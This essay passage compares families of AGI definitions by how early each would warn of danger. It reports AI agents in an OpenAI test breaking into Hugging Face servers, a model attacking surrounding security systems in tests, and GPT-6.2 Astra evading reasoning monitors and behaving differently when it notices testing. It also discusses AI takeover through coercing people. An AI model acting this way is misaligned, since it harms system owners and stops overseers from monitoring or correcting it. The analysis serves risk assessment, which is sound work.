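These scores measure how well a definition would settle a public dispute. Aguilera Briones notes that someone who wanted to trigger protective action early would weigh the criteria differently and could reasonably accept false positives. This can reverse the ranking. A model that could break into any computer on Earth but stored no long-term memories would score at most 90 percent on the ten-ability test, so it would not be AGI under one of the two best-scoring definitions, while the worst-scoring definition would have been met much earlier.

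A vague definition is seriously flawed for deciding whether a system qualifies as AGI, but it can still be used to warn of risk if doubtful cases count as positive. OpenAI used that rule in August when it acted on a danger it could not rule out.

### Toner's argument about uneven capabilities

Helen Toner expects "big gaps" between the dates when AI meets different definitions of AGI, because AI's capabilities are uneven. Testing an AI for one ability is therefore not a reliable way to guess at its others, as it would be with people, whose abilities tend to go together. A person who can find unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser can almost certainly also remember last week's meeting, fill in a tax form and learn a new job.

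Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, because the original ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

The milestones Toner would use instead include automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, AI that could do without people because it no longer needs them for energy or chips, and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. Separate milestones help manage risk because they call for different precautions. For example, evidence of automated research is a reason to slow down training, and evidence of fully adaptable AI workers is a reason to change the tax system.

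Toner also suggests describing vivid outcomes, such as a civilization whose energy output grows tenfold every year. Describing such outcomes makes a forecaster's beliefs clear, but they would be useless as warnings, because the transformation would be well under way before anyone could observe them.

One reader replied to Toner that motives matter as well as unevenness, since people who gain from announcing AGI will adjust the definition until they can do so. Specific milestones make this harder but don't prevent it, because a company could still argue about what counts as "fully" automated research.

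### The case that labor definitions warn too late

The Charter defines AGI by ability, so in principle a system could be called AGI before employers adopt it. In practice, much of the evidence that AI can do a job comes from employers who have tried it. But a system can be dangerous before any employer adopts it. Labor statistics could not have given warning of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were taking part in a test inside OpenAI. They ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

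Manual jobs cause a further delay. Suppose manual work earns 40 percent of an economy's wages and other work earns 60 percent. An AI system that outperforms people at four-fifths of the non-manual work covers 0.8 × 60 = 48 percent of wages. That is just short of "most," even though the system might be better than any human at virology, programming and military planning.

The strongest objection is that some dangerous skills need little general competence. In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that Astra could take over a computer after its hardened browser opened a single web file. In another test, the model combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's permissions into full control. If security researchers earn 0.1% of a country's wages, a system that surpasses all of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to a labor score.

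### Research as paid work

AI research is itself paid work, so one reply is that the labor and self-improvement definitions overlap. But the overlap is guaranteed only if a definition requires *all* paid work. The Charter requires only most economically valuable work, so a system could meet its definition without being able to do AI research.

Tracking automation by occupation makes the overlap more useful. Ajeya Cotra writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI companies are already trying as hard as they can to automate their own research. Cotra doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI can do the work. If Cotra is right, the automated share of AI researchers' work would rise well before the national average. OpenAI's count of research tasks that agents finish without help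 already measures automation in this occupation.

This reply is a good defense of measuring labor, but the warning would come from the figures for AI research. Averaging them with the figures for cooks and accountants would hide that warning.

### Losing control by losing economic importance

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to serve people. That reason weakens as AI takes over those roles. The effects can reinforce each other. A company that earns more from AI has more to spend on lobbying, and a government that depends on that company's taxes is less likely to restrain it.

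On this view, replacing human labor is itself part of the danger, and the danger could become serious before AI does most of the work. Suppose $80 of every $100 in tax comes from wages and $20 from companies. Suppose also that when AI replaces a worker, the wage becomes company income taxed at the same rate. Once AI has taken over 37.5 percent of wage income, each source provides $50. Beyond that point the government depends more on companies than on workers for tax revenue, although people still do most of the work.

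People would still have their votes if hardly anyone worked, but it is unclear how much power those votes would give them. Retired people do little paid work and are a powerful group in most democracies, but their governments still rely on people of working age. Their example is therefore weak evidence about a country where hardly anyone works.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a strong reason to track what happens to work, but a weaker defense of the Charter's definition, which is about what AI could do. Disempowerment depends on how much income and influence people have actually lost, so the harm doesn't occur until AI is adopted. A measure of this risk is therefore not flawed if it also changes only after adoption. Employment, wages and labor's share of national income would all be better indicators than a test of ability.

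### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

A third reply is that taking over the world would require broad practical competence, including the manual skills that delay when AI meets a labor definition. Cotra has proposed a milestone based on this idea, a "completely self-sufficient AI population." It consists of AI systems and the chips, power supply, factories and robots they depend on, and it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

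Just to keep running, the systems would have to operate robots that maintain the power grid and repair the buildings that house the chips. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips and build new power plants. They would also need new science and technology as materials ran short or the environment changed. In early 2026, Cotra thought a population of such systems might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

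This milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run power plants but people still ran all of them, the AI population would not count as self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage, and expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their operations as soon as they can. Disagreement with that prediction is about the future, which makes it more useful than disagreement about the meaning of "cognitive tasks."

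Cotra chose the milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. The labor measure most relevant to this risk would therefore cover electricians, miners and machinists, especially those who keep chip factories and power stations running.

The milestone could still come too late to warn of several kinds of catastrophe. A terrorist could use AI to make a pathogen long before any AI population could survive alone, and an AI system that did not care about its own survival would have no reason to wait until then to cause harm. Cotra acknowledges that AI could take control while it still needed people for physical tasks, by manipulating or coercing them. The milestone is also hard to measure, since nobody can test it by removing all the humans. Cotra expects a period when robots do much of the work and nobody knows how replaceable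 the remaining people are.

Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions, and recommends asking how a misaligned system would try to become *more* self-sufficient, then watching for signs of it. Smaller tests could help, such as an operator checking whether a data center can run for a month with nobody entering the building.

### How the four families compare

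The table applies the five questions to the four families of definition.

| Question | Cognitive | Self-improvement | Labor | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers before the danger? | Loose versions do. Strict ones may wait for a last weakness, such as poor memory, to disappear | Yes for dangers caused by fast progress, if the threshold is well below full automation | Too late for misuse. Possibly in time for gradual disempowerment, if the threshold is below "most" | Probably not, because sales come after the ability exists |
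| Misses which dangers? | Systems with one dangerous skill and many weaknesses | Attacks using models that are poor at research | Unreleased systems and skills that few people are paid for | Anything a company keeps in-house or gives away |
| Raises false alarms? | Often in loose versions | Sometimes, if research speeds up and then reaches a bottleneck | Sometimes, since many harmless narrow programs could qualify together | Often, since a popular product can be quite modest |
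| Measurable? | Yes, once someone fixes the tests | Partly, using data that companies keep private | For samples of work, but not for the whole economy | Yes for past profits, but not for the "ability" to make them |
| Easy to bend? | Yes, by choosing tasks, though less so with a list that psychologists had already settled | Yes, because companies hold the data and usually judge themselves | Yes, by choosing jobs or deciding how to count ties | Yes, through prices and accounting |

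Definitions based on self-improvement give the most timely warning, but they are especially easy for companies to bend to suit themselves. Aguilera Briones points out that the companies bound by the thresholds in safety policies also wrote them. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on the advice of an internal group, while Anthropic publishes a log of changes and says it wants independent review. Outside evaluators with access to the data, like those METR has sent to Anthropic, protect against this bending better than more precise wording does.

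Whether a company loosens or tightens its definition of AGI depends on the consequences of using the term. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era," and Siegler remarks that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using what had become a marketing term. If a law required expensive safeguards for AGI, OpenAI would have a reason to deny Brockman's claim.

None of the four families of definitions covers how a system tends to behave or whether people can see what it is doing. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 percent of the time. Astra never did, although it is far better at hacking.

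But Astra was also harder to monitor, which OpenAI called a serious decline, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in some tests its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and that it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. This could weaken any definition based on scores, because a model that behaves differently when it notices a test could hide an ability as well as a bad tendency.

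### The position in autumn 2026

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on September 1, 2026, so the definitions can be compared by whether they were met before then. That date is late for judging a warning, because the first serious incident, the Hugging Face break-in, happened in July. The model mainly responsible was comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level below Critical. A definition first met in August would have come before Astra's rating but after the break-in.

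Three of the families need two rows each, because a loose reading and a strict one give different results.

| Definition | Triggered before September 1? | Triggered by early December? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, loose: better than people at many or most cognitive tasks | Yes. Aguilera Briones found that this reading could already certify the systems of 2024 and 2025 if the choice of tasks was favorable | Yes. Later models were stronger, and the threshold had not risen |
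| Cognitive, strict: equal to a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | No evidence that it had. GPT-5 scored 57 percent in 2025, with zero for storing long-term memories | Still unproven. A paper from November 2026 was still using the 2025 scores |
| Self-improvement, partial: AI substantially speeds up AI research | Plausibly, but no company had said so. METR later judged that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | Yes. Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met its threshold, and OpenAI gave a released model its High rating on November 17 |
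| Self-improvement, full: AI does all or nearly all AI research | No. People still chose the research questions and often had to step in | No. OpenAI was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028 |
| Labor, loose: matches professionals on most tasks in a sample of office work | Yes. The top model won or tied 74 percent of GDPval comparisons by February | Yes. Nothing had reversed that result |
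| Labor, strict: the Charter's "most economically valuable work" | No. The best agent completed 15.8 percent of freelance projects in July, and physical work counts too | No. None of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and physical work remained |
| Profit: able to generate about $100 billion | No. OpenAI was losing money, and its contract had dropped the AGI condition in April | No. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter |

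Before OpenAI rated Astra, AI had clearly met only the loose cognitive and labor readings of AGI. Some people were already applying the Charter's definition loosely. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met that definition. Cotra disagreed, pointing out that the model could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

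Someone who had treated Ball's claim as a warning would have had about six months to prepare before the Hugging Face break-in, which is a point in favor of loose definitions. AI's abilities are uneven, but better training often improves many of them together, so a broad measure gives some information about a specific danger. The warning would not have identified which danger to prepare for, though, and a company might have spent those six months on retraining programs when it needed to isolate its test environments.

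Someone who waited for OpenAI to declare AGI would have had no warning before the release. Brockman announced it on September 3, the day of the release and two days after the cybersecurity rating. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in the series that Chollet's definition relies on. A person who equates AGI with learning unfamiliar tasks could reasonably take that score as a sign that AGI had arrived, but it would also have come after the rating. Astra did less well on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. TechSpot notes that it scored 57.2 percent, behind several Claude models.

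The case for the self-improvement definition depends on when people could have known that AI was speeding up research. Some signs were available by the time Astra was released. Fried reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. But Anthropic's statement came ten weeks after Astra's cybersecurity rating, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out a week after that. The November system card describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model OpenAI had released *externally* that reached High for self-improvement, so an internal model may have reached that level earlier. The ability itself may well have given a timely warning, even though the public announcements did not.

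OpenAI released a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, alongside GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, both were rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons, but Sol did not reach High for self-improvement. A company that used self-improvement as its only trigger for tighter safeguards would have applied them to Astra but released Sol as an ordinary product, despite Sol's Critical rating for cybersecurity.
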